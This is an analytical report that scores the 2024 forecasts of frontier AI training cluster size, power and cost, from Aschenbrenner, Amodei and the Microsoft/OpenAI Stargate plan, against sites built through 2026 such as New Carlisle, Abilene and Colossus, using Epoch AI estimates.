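# Projected and realized costs of frontier AI training clusters, 2024 to 2026

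## What a training cluster costs and how a prediction about it can be scored

A training cluster is a collection of specialized computer chips, networked so that they can all train one AI model together. The cluster behind GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, probably had about 25,000 chips. The largest AI sites of late 2026 have several hundred thousand. In 2024, several people close to the industry predicted that the biggest cluster would cost billions of dollars that year, tens of billions around 2026, hundreds of billions around 2028 and a trillion around 2030. With 2026 nearly over, we can compare the first two predictions with what companies built.

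The comparison is easy to get wrong because people use the word "cost" for three different sums. Capital cost is the price of building the cluster. The cost of a training run, the computation that produces one model, is smaller because a run uses only part of the cluster's working life. An announced sum may cover many sites and many years. The $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project, for example, covers seven American sites due by 2029, according to *OpenAI Stargate* by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes estimates of power, computing capacity and cost for 99 AI data centers around the world.

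### What the money buys

The inside of an AI data center is mostly racks of servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. The water releases the heat outdoors, either in towers where some of the water evaporates or through chillers with large fans.

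Most published figures describe a site rather than a cluster. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one site if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), have the same chip owner or operator, and run AI hardware. The buildings might not be networked together, and the owner may also use them for experiments and for serving customers, so the size of a site is an upper limit on the size of the training cluster inside it.

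Capital cost includes the servers and the network between them, the building, the cooling and electrical equipment, substations, fiber cabling, construction labor and land. Electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and water are running costs and are not included. Epoch AI also estimates that a typical site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion per year, with the capital cost spread over the life of the assets. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment stays useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if it stays useful for seven.

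### GPT-4: the run and the cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguished the cost of GPT-4's training run from the cost of its cluster in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The $100 million that people often said GPT-4 cost to train is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for three months. Aschenbrenner used two methods to estimate that the cluster itself cost about $500 million.

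One way to estimate the cluster's cost starts from rent. Public estimates put the cluster at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At $1 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $219 million a year, or between $440 million and $660 million over two to three years, roughly the period over which an owner would want the money back. The other way starts from the purchase price. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, is two to three times as fast as the A100, so about 10,000 H100s could do the same work. At $25,000 each, they would cost $250 million. Chips make up around half the cost of a cluster, so the whole cluster would cost about $500 million.

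The two methods give similar results, but neither is precise. The second uses the price of chips that the cluster did not contain. At $1 per chip per hour, renting 25,000 chips for three months comes to about $55 million, so the $100 million figure must reflect a higher rent or a longer run. The cluster could have cost somewhat more or less than five times as much as the run.

Aschenbrenner argued that the cost of the whole cluster is the figure that matters, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and a developer also needs the chips for preliminary experiments, failed runs and other models. This seems right for questions about investment, but the cost of the training run is the proper figure for what one model cost. A "$10 billion model" is a much bigger claim than a "$10 billion cluster", because at GPT-4's ratio of cluster cost to run cost, it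 would require a $50 billion cluster.

The purchase-price route also uses the H100-equivalent, a unit that recurs in nearly every prediction. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines it as the total peak speed of all the chips at a site, in 8-bit operations per second, divided by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the peak speed of one H100. Raw chip counts are a poor substitute because chips differ in speed. The first 110,000 or so GB200 processors at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Memphis, equal 278,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, equal only 300,000, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026).

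An H100-equivalent measures theoretical speed, and it is ambiguous for older chips. The A100, for example, has no 8-bit floating-point mode. If one divides Epoch AI's figure for its speed, 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, by the H100's 8-bit speed, the GPT-4 cluster comes to about 3,800 H100-equivalents instead of Aschenbrenner's 10,000. Growth "since GPT-4" can therefore differ by a factor of 2.6 depending only on the conversion used. Predictions of absolute numbers, such as 100,000 or a million H100-equivalents, are safer to score.

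### Gigawatts, and the price of one

Power is the other common measure, and it too can refer to several quantities. Server power is the electrical capacity available to the AI servers alone. IT power covers all the computing equipment and is about 1.14 times as large. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about the site. These are all capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

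Companies seldom specify which measure of power they mean. SpaceX listed the first part of Colossus 2 at "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" in its stock-market filing. Epoch AI interpreted this as server power and converted it to 239 megawatts of IT power.

The New Carlisle site passed one gigawatt of facility power about seven months before it passed one gigawatt of IT power. Amazon built the site, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five more buildings came into operation there on March 23, 2026, bringing IT power to 910 megawatts. Multiplying that by 1.2 gives about 1,090 megawatts of facility power. IT power did not pass one gigawatt until October 19, when two more buildings brought it to 1,037 megawatts. Stargate's eight-building site in Abilene, Texas, never reaches one gigawatt of IT power. It has 824 megawatts of IT power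 and about 1,180 megawatts of facility power.

The 2024 predictions are closer to facility power. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* allowed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which he meant to include cooling, networking and storage. In late 2025, Epoch AI forecast when several sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, but its site rankings a year later used IT power.

The price of a gigawatt also depends on which power is being measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, mechanical and electrical equipment, labor and land. Epoch's later estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works. The later figure is lower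 because the power measure changed, not because chips became cheaper. Dividing the older figures by 1.14 gives the newer ones almost exactly.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a September 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution, puts the cost at about $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power. This is about $49 billion per gigawatt of power available for computing, which is higher than $44 billion. The paper's example is a campus that draws 200 megawatts in total, with 166.7 megawatts available for computing. It costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. A draft from March specifies that power infrastructure includes items such as substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection, and that computing equipment includes networking and storage as well as the chips and their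 servers.

Put on a common footing, with an overhead of 20 percent for cooling and the rest, the two estimates compare as follows.

| Cost of one gigawatt of | Epoch AI | Van Nieuwerburgh |
|---|---|---|
| server power | $44 billion | $56 billion |
| IT power | $38 billion | $49 billion |
| facility power | $32 billion | $41 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures are about 30 percent higher than Epoch AI's, both for the computing equipment and for everything else. Some of the difference may come from the hardware, since he assumed racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, while Epoch AI applies one price per watt to every kind of chip, reasoning that chip cost per watt has barely changed over time. Neither breakdown has an obvious category for a private power plant, but Abilene and Colossus 2 both rely on their own gas turbines, so even the higher estimate could be too low for sites like those.

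### How outsiders estimate a site's size and cost

Owners rarely publish what a site cost or how many chips it holds. Most figures for individual sites come from Epoch AI, whose researchers begin with satellite images. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. The researchers then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They use the site's total cooling capacity to estimate its IT power.

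The researchers check their estimates against permits and company statements. Installing diesel generators normally requires an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling; the water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same amount. When a company discloses its chip count, the researchers multiply it by the server power per chip, which is more reliable than counting fans.

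Where nobody has disclosed the chips, the researchers infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time, and estimate the number by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs. They calculate capital cost by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. The published cost of a site is therefore its power estimate converted to dollars, and is not independent evidence of what the owner spent.

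Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. The model's results have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values, although the researchers tuned it partly on those same values. The researchers expect an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site with an estimated gigawatt of IT power, that range implies a capital cost of $27 billion to $53 billion, not counting uncertainty in the price per gigawatt.

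Larger mistakes happen. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated one building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as impossible for its size. Estimates of computing capacity also depend on guesses about chips, so they can change even when the power estimate barely does. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the group cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, while its power estimate went from 199 to 197 megawatts.

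Dates are even less certain. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building goes into operation 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Some companies use "operational" to mean that a site has begun to draw power, while others mean that a cluster is running. In April 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, wrote that 200 megawatts were operational there. In response, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved its date for 600 megawatts from April 1 to late May and its date for the last two buildings from July to November. An estimated date with no company statement behind it could easily be off by about three months. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon's buildings have no external cooling equipment to count, and the March and October dates are based mostly on how long earlier buildings took.

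There may also be a site that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in smaller data centers, which are harder to find. A gigawatt site would be hard to hide because it needs so much outdoor equipment and so many construction workers.

### Rules for scoring

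A site is first announced, then under construction, then operational, and only operational capacity counts as delivered. The ranking of sites depends on the stage used. In early November 2026, New Carlisle led Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) with 1,037 megawatts of IT power in operation, while Fairwater in Wisconsin led on planned capacity with 2,263 megawatts, due in 2028. A prediction for 2026 must be scored against the capacity operating by early December of that year.

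The basic unit is one site. Developers can also link several sites and train one model across them, to use spare power wherever they find it. When Epoch AI launched its database in late 2025, its best guess was that training within a single site would remain normal for about two more years. Counting linked sites as one cluster makes the largest cluster bigger, which favors the predictions, while counting only the chips used for training makes it smaller. Colossus 2, for example, serves three companies: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools. Owners seldom disclose how they divide a site between training and other work, so the training-only count is usually a guess. Where either count would change a verdict, it should be scored separately and shown beside the single-site result.

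To score predictions that give only vague sums, this report takes "billions" to mean $1 billion to $10 billion, "tens of billions" to mean $10 billion to $100 billion, and "hundreds of billions" to mean $100 billion to $1 trillion. A site costs tens of billions if its IT power is between about 260 megawatts and 2.6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price, or between about 200 megawatts and 2 gigawatts at Van Nieuwerburgh's. Both prices therefore put a site near one gigawatt in the same range. For larger sites, the choice of price matters between about 2 and 2.6 gigawatts, where a cluster costs more than $100 billion only at Van Nieuwerburgh's price.

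Ranges this wide make it easy for a prediction to count as a hit. Predicted costs rose about tenfold every two years, so a site at the bottom of a range and a site at the top would both count, even though they are two years apart on the predicted path. A site's position within the range is a better indication of whether the prediction ran early or late. At a constant growth rate, the halfway point of "tens of billions" is about $32 billion.

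## The predictions of 2024: from $10 billion to a trillion dollars

A handful of people made the 2024 forecasts over about eight months. In March, a news report described a $100 billion machine that Microsoft and OpenAI had in mind for 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave dollar figures in interviews in April, June and November. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June. His forecast is the best place to start because he gives a size, price and power requirement for every date and explains where they came from.

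### Aschenbrenner's table

*Situational Awareness* gives these figures for the largest training cluster, which Aschenbrenner described as rough back-of-the-envelope calculations.

| Year (approximate) | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
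| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | over 20% of US electricity production |

The number of H100-equivalents follows from a single growth rate. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly 3.2 times a year, or ten times every two years. He started from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, so the 2026 row strictly refers to August of that year. Four more months at the same rate would turn a million H100-equivalents into about 1.5 million by December, but he marked every date as approximate, so the difference matters little.

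Applying this growth rate to clusters assumes that they have to grow as fast as the computation in training runs. That is true only if runs stay the same length and developers use the chips in the same way, because the amount of computation depends on how long a run lasts as well as on the number and speed of the chips.

The power column applies Aschenbrenner's allowance of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent to every year. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the total is about 1,400 watts when cooling, networking and storage are included. One kilowatt therefore allows for only a modest gain in efficiency over eight years. If chips improved more than that, he expected developers to use the same power to do more computing. The comparison with US electricity production is correct, since 100 gigawatts running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours,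 about 21 percent of the 4,250 the country produced.

Aschenbrenner's cost estimate of $1 trillion does not match the rate of improvement he assumed. At an unchanged price per unit of computing, a cluster 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. He wrote that this would fall to $1 trillion if price-performance improved by something like 35 percent a year. Eight years of improvement at that rate would make computing about 11 times cheaper, which gives a cost of about $450 billion. A cost of $1 trillion corresponds to an improvement of only 22 percent a year.

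| Year | Cost with no improvement | With 35% a year | With 22% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $5 billion | $2.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion | $15 billion | $22 billion |
| 2028 | $500 billion | $83 billion | $150 billion |
| 2030 | $5 trillion | $450 billion | $1 trillion |

Aschenbrenner may have counted the improvement only from 2024, since one of his two estimates of the GPT-4 cluster's cost used the price of an H100. Six years of improvement would give about $830 billion, which rounds to $1 trillion. He also wrote that a $1 trillion cluster might be about three times as powerful as the one in his table, a margin wide enough to cover the discrepancy.

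The discrepancy does affect how to read the vaguer cost labels. His assumptions put the 2026 cluster at $15 billion to $22 billion, in the lower part of "tens of billions". A $40 billion cluster in 2026 would match the label but cost about twice as much as his assumptions imply. For 2028, the 35 percent rate puts the cluster under $100 billion, below the range the label gives.

The cost and power figures also do not fit together well. GPT-4's cluster works out at $50 billion per gigawatt and the 2030 cluster at $10 billion, because Aschenbrenner assumed that a given amount of computing would get cheaper every year but keep using the same amount of power. If the cost of chips per watt stays constant, as Epoch AI assumes, computing gets cheaper only as fast as it gets more power-efficient. After four years of 35 percent annual improvement in both, a million H100-equivalents would need about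 300 megawatts. A cluster that used a gigawatt would have far more computing capacity than the one in the 2026 row, and it would cost $32 billion to $41 billion at the later prices of Epoch AI and Van Nieuwerburgh. The predictions for computing capacity, power and cost therefore need separate scores, because they are unlikely to all come true in the same year.

### Why he thought it could happen

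Aschenbrenner based his case for this spending on AI revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling in six months. Extending this trend, he projected an annual rate of about $10 billion by early 2025 and, "very naively", $100 billion for a big technology company by the middle of 2026. To show that customers might spend this much, he noted that Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect about $140 billion a year.

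He considered power a bigger obstacle than money. People planning clusters in San Francisco were already asking where they could find 10 gigawatts, and power contracts and construction took longer to arrange than chips. He proposed using natural gas. He estimated that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and about $100 billion of power plants, which would take about two years to build. He thought making enough turbines would be harder than drilling the wells, but doable. He thought the main barriers in the United States were permits, regulation and technology companies' climate commitments.

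Aschenbrenner separately forecast that the world's total investment in AI would be about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He assumed this total would roughly double every year, and that spending on the largest clusters would grow faster because a few leading developers would take a rising share of the world's chips. With price-performance improving by 22 percent a year, the cost of the largest cluster would rise from about 2 percent of one year's investment in 2024 to about 12 percent in 2030. He supported the total with a forecast from the chip company AMD, which expected sales of AI chips to reach $400 billion by 2027. He took this to imply more than $700 billion of AI spending overall, somewhat less than the $1 trillion he expected that year.

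The forecast for total spending could prove right even if the forecast for cluster size proves wrong. Companies could spend $500 billion in a year but spread it across dozens of sites, none close to the predicted size, especially if they need most of their chips to serve customers. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta was buying 350,000 H100s but had only about 45,000 of them in its largest training clusters.

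### The $100 billion machine planned for 2028

Aschenbrenner's evidence for his 2028 row included a plan that had leaked to the press. On March 29, 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a supercomputer with millions of AI chips. They called it Stargate, a name that OpenAI later used for the separate $500 billion project. The machine could cost as much as $100 billion, according to one person who had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another who had seen some of Microsoft's first cost estimates.

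Stargate was due to launch in 2028, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). It was the last of five phases, and Microsoft was already working on a smaller fourth-phase machine planned for around 2026. Reuters added that the whole plan might cost more than $115 billion, over three times Microsoft's capital expenditure in the previous year. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*, drawing on the same report, added that the fourth-phase machine could cost $10 billion and that an expansion of Stargate by 2030 might need up to 5 gigawatts.

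The Information also wrote that Stargate would cost 100 times as much as some of the biggest data centers of the time, which implies that those cost about $1 billion. Costs would then rise from $1 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2028. Aschenbrenner's labels show the same tenfold growth every two years, although his assumptions imply a more expensive machine in 2026.

The leak is better evidence of what the two companies wanted than of what they had decided to build. One source told The Information that Microsoft's decision would depend on whether OpenAI could make its AI substantially more capable. Microsoft did not comment directly on the launch plans, and DCD, a data center trade publication, wrote later in 2024 that Microsoft disputed that it was considering such a facility. DCD had also obtained a document in which OpenAI described to the White House the economic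 benefits of a 5-gigawatt data center with about two million chips. An OpenAI source said the 5-gigawatt figure was "illustrative", and DCD doubted that a site of that size could make economic sense or get enough power.

### Amodei's forecasts: models or clusters?

People took Amodei's forecasts seriously because his company was training some of the largest models and knew what it was about to spend. The forecasts are hard to check for accuracy because he did not always make clear what the money would be spent on.

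He had made a first version of this prediction in *Improving AI*, a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha published in September 2023. He said that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million, and he expected models "on the order of $1B" in 2024 and "several billion, perhaps even $10B" in 2025.

On April 12, 2024, in The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), Amodei gave a somewhat later date for the larger sum. He said that existing models still cost about $100 million to train, that models already in training were "closer in cost to $1 billion", and that "in 2025 and 2026, we'll get more towards $5 or $10 billion." He clearly meant the cost of a training run, because he had just explained that the cost comes from the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, since developers usually rent them by the hour. At GPT-4's ratio of cluster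 cost to run cost, a run of $5 billion to $10 billion would need a cluster costing $25 billion to $50 billion, which is more than Aschenbrenner's assumptions imply for 2026.

Dario Amodei made the boldest statement on a podcast by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The episode's page, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), is dated June 26. Amodei again said that models cost $100 million and that some in training were "more like a billion". He then spoke of going to "ten or a hundred billion", which he thought "will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*. His main point was that if spending reached that level, and algorithms and chips kept improving, there was a good chance of models that were better than most humans at most things.

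Both Tom's Hardware and ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* took these figures as the cost of training a model, which is the natural reading. The lower figure is the April forecast with an extra year allowed. The higher one is hard to take literally. At GPT-4's ratio, a $100 billion training run would need a cluster costing about $500 billion, half of what Aschenbrenner expected the whole world to invest in AI in 2027. Amodei was probably giving an order of magnitude in conversation, and his forecast was loose, with a tenfold range and a three-year window.

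In November 2024, Dario Amodei gave year-by-year estimates on a podcast with Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he guessed that most leading companies were "operating in roughly 1 billion scale, plus or minus a factor of three" for models that already existed or were being trained. He expected "a few billion" the next year and said that in 2026 "we may go to above 10 billion". For 2027, he referred to clusters rather than models: "probably by 2027, their ambitions to build hundred billion dollar clusters." He then said, "I think all of that actually will happen."

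The statement refers first to models and then to clusters, and journalists interpreted it differently. DCD wrote about $100 billion data centers, while the Marketing AI Institute described the 2026 figure as the cost of training a single model. "Above 10 billion" in 2026 is a cautious forecast for the cost of a cluster, below what Aschenbrenner's assumptions give, but a single training run at that cost would require a cluster costing more than $50 billion.

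The word "ambitions" causes a similar problem, because companies could have the ambition to build a $100 billion cluster in 2027 without having started construction. But Amodei said straight afterwards that he expected it all to happen, so it seems fair to count this as a forecast that such clusters would be built, though it is unclear whether he meant they would be started or finished in 2027. For 2026 he said only that companies "may" pass $10 billion.

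Over these fourteen months, the predicted date for the $10 billion model slipped by about a year, from "perhaps" 2025 to 2026. The date for the $1 billion model hardly moved, from 2024 to late 2024 or early 2025. The $100 billion figure first appeared in June as a possible cost for a model, but by November it was the cost of a cluster. The November prediction is about five times smaller if the ratio of cluster cost to model cost is the same as GPT-4's.

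### What past trends implied

Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. This fits well with Aschenbrenner's forecast for clusters. If computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.2 a year while price-performance improves by 22 to 35 percent, costs grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year. His trillion-dollar cluster continued the past trend in spending, and his only unusual assumption was that the trend would last until 2030.

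Amodei's April forecast was much steeper. At the historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million in April 2024 to about $1 billion at the end of 2026, while he expected $5 billion to $10 billion. Most of the difference comes from his claim, which outsiders could not check, that models costing nearly $1 billion were already in training. If such a model appeared in early 2025, the historical rate would bring the cost to about $5 billion by the end of 2026, the bottom of his range.

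### How large could one site become?

In August 2024, Epoch AI published a study of whether training could keep growing until 2030. The researchers examined four possible limits: electric power, chip production, training data and latency (delays because some steps of a computation must wait for others). They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, the same growth as in Aschenbrenner's table. The researchers expected power to become a constraint first, then chip supply.

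The surprising difference is in the amount of power. Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster needs 100 gigawatts, and Epoch AI calculated that a run with the same growth in computation would need about 6. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s with about 27 megawatts of power. Their 2030 run was 5,000 times as large. Multiplying the power by 5,000 gives 135 gigawatts, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure, but they then divided by 24 to account for three changes:

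- Chips would become four times as power-efficient by 2030 if the trend since 2010 continued.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which takes about half the power.
- Training runs would last three times as long, or about seven months instead of Llama's 72 days.

The first two changes are fairly safe extrapolations, though Aschenbrenner thought chip designers would soon exhaust the gains from lower precision. The third depends on developers, who may not want to wait so long for a model when algorithms are improving quickly. If runs stayed at 72 days, the calculation would give 17 gigawatts, which is still only a sixth of Aschenbrenner's figure.

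At the later prices from Epoch AI and Van Nieuwerburgh, a 6-gigawatt site would cost roughly $190 billion to $250 billion. If Epoch AI's assumptions were right, AI developers could spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars to get the growth in training that Aschenbrenner associated with a trillion-dollar cluster. They could still build the larger cluster and use it for larger training runs or to serve more customers.

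Epoch AI thought that a single site could likely get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030. The evidence for the lower end was solid because Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, although two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 megawatts. The upper end relied on press reports about plans such as Stargate. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, had said that there were places for a 1-gigawatt site but that a place for a 5-gigawatt site would be hard to find. Only about 27 US power plants had a capacity above 2.5 gigawatts, most of their output was probably already under contract, and the most recent plants above 3 gigawatts had taken around five years to build.

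Epoch AI considered a site above 10 gigawatts unlikely. Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, had nearly 300 data centers with a combined capacity of 5 gigawatts, which Epoch AI expected to reach about 10 by 2030. A 10-gigawatt cluster would then need as much power as all the data centers in the region. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's forecast of a cluster that size by 2028. The two forecasts are compatible for 2026, since Epoch AI considered a gigawatt feasible, although its study gave no date earlier than 2030.

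Linking several sites would get around the limit. Epoch AI estimated that American data centers of all kinds would have about 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which about 30 would be available for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and used 80 percent of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts for that run. Epoch's range was 2 to 45 gigawatts, still well short of Aschenbrenner's 100. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that power would be much easier to find for a cluster spread over many locations, so his 2028 and 2030 projections may be more plausible for linked sites than for a single one.

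The researchers noted that growth on this scale would take hundreds of billions of dollars, but they left it to others to analyze thoroughly whether anyone would invest that much. They also allowed that a company willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could get significantly more power than they had estimated.

### The doubters

The best-known skeptics of 2024 doubted that the spending on clusters would pay off. They did not predict that the clusters would stay small, which is a separate claim that mostly needs different evidence.

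In June, the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI* (2024), a collection of interviews and analyses about the roughly $1 trillion it expected companies to spend on AI infrastructure in the coming years. In it, Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the early internet had replaced expensive services with cheap ones, while AI was replacing low-wage work with very expensive technology. His team had found that AI could update historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He did not assume prices would fall, because Nvidia had no serious competitor.

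Covello nevertheless expected the building to continue. He said big technology companies had "no choice", and he advised investors to hold shares in chip makers and utilities. He thought investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months, or by the end of 2025, but he did not expect companies to cut spending until the economy weakened and profits fell. Because he predicted continued construction, ever larger clusters cannot prove him wrong. He would be wrong if AI turned out to do complex and valuable work at a price that customers would pay, rather than leaving companies with expensive capacity that few people needed.

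Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a more precise forecast in the same publication. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the economy and assumed that 23 percent of those would be cost-effective to automate within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With average labor savings of 27 percent on each, he estimated that productivity would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over the decade, or 0.53 percent after allowing for harder tasks. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expected about 9 percent. They disagreed mainly over how many tasks AI would automate and whether displaced workers would move into new kinds of work. Neither forecast can be settled by 2026. Acemoglu declined to guess how much of the investment would be wasted.

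Two warnings in the publication apply more directly to the size of clusters. Goldman Sachs' semiconductor analysts expected shortages of advanced memory and chip packaging to hold back AI for the next few years. Brian Janous, a former vice president of energy at Microsoft, expected a painful shortage of power, because American utilities had seen almost no growth in demand for nearly two decades and were not prepared for demand to rise. If either warning was right, the large sites would be finished late or be smaller than planned, however much money the companies had.

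In *AI's $600B Question*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in June 2024, Sequoia partner David Cahn estimated the yearly revenue needed to justify spending on AI data centers. He doubled Nvidia's expected yearly revenue to get the full cost of the data centers, then doubled that cost so that the companies buying the computing could earn a 50 percent margin. The result was $600 billion, which implies Nvidia revenue of $150 billion. He then made what he considered generous assumptions about new AI revenue: $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, $5 billion each for six other companies, and some for a few more. This left a gap of $500 billion, up from $125 billion in his first version nine months earlier.

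Cahn's calculation overstates the gap because it compares revenue over different periods. The $600 billion is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole lifetime, as he later explained, but he subtracted only a single year's revenue. Chips that earned $100 billion a year for five years would nearly close the gap. But companies buy more chips every year, and each year's purchases need their own revenue. Cahn also expected chips to lose value quickly as Nvidia released better ones.

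Cahn and Aschenbrenner disagreed most sharply about revenue. Cahn considered $10 billion a year generous for Google or Microsoft, while Aschenbrenner thought one of the big companies might reach $100 billion by the middle of 2026. Cahn expected AI to create a great deal of value eventually, with the losses falling mainly on investors while startups benefited from cheap computing. He would have been right if rental prices had fallen close to running costs, older chips had lost their value early and their owners had lost money. He also predicted that demand for chips would drop once companies had stockpiled enough of them, and this was the part of his forecast that could have slowed the growth of clusters.

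In *AI's $1.5T Question* (July 2026), Cahn raised the required revenue to $1.5 trillion but conceded that AI coding had opened a clearer path to earning it. Anthropic alone was rumored to have reached $60 billion in annualized revenue.

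## 2024: Colossus and the first clusters of 100,000 chips

In his table, Aschenbrenner projected a 2024 training cluster with 100,000 H100-equivalents that would cost billions of dollars and use 100 megawatts. In September 2024, xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, finished a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. The company is now called SpaceXAI, and the cluster is known as Colossus 1.

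### From factory to cluster in four months

xAI put the chips in an empty Electrolux appliance factory. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, explained why a company might want an old factory: no single data center building had room for a new installation of about 150 megawatts, which is what 100,000 H100s need. Other developers planned to spread their chips over several buildings on a campus. The prize was a machine that could repeat GPT-4's training run in about four days.

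xAI says it built Colossus in 122 days. Most accounts repeat this figure, including Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by Supermicro, which helped build the cluster. The figure is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first work on the site to April 24, 2024, and the full 100,000 chips to September 2, 131 days later. xAI probably saved a good deal of time by starting with a finished building shell. By comparison, Google began clearing land for a new building at Papillion, Nebraska, in March 2020 and had it running by about January 2023.

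Electricity was harder to get than a building. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power producer, approved a supply of more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. Fortune (2024) reported that the city utility expected the site to use up to 150 megawatts. xAI supplemented the grid with temporary gas turbines.

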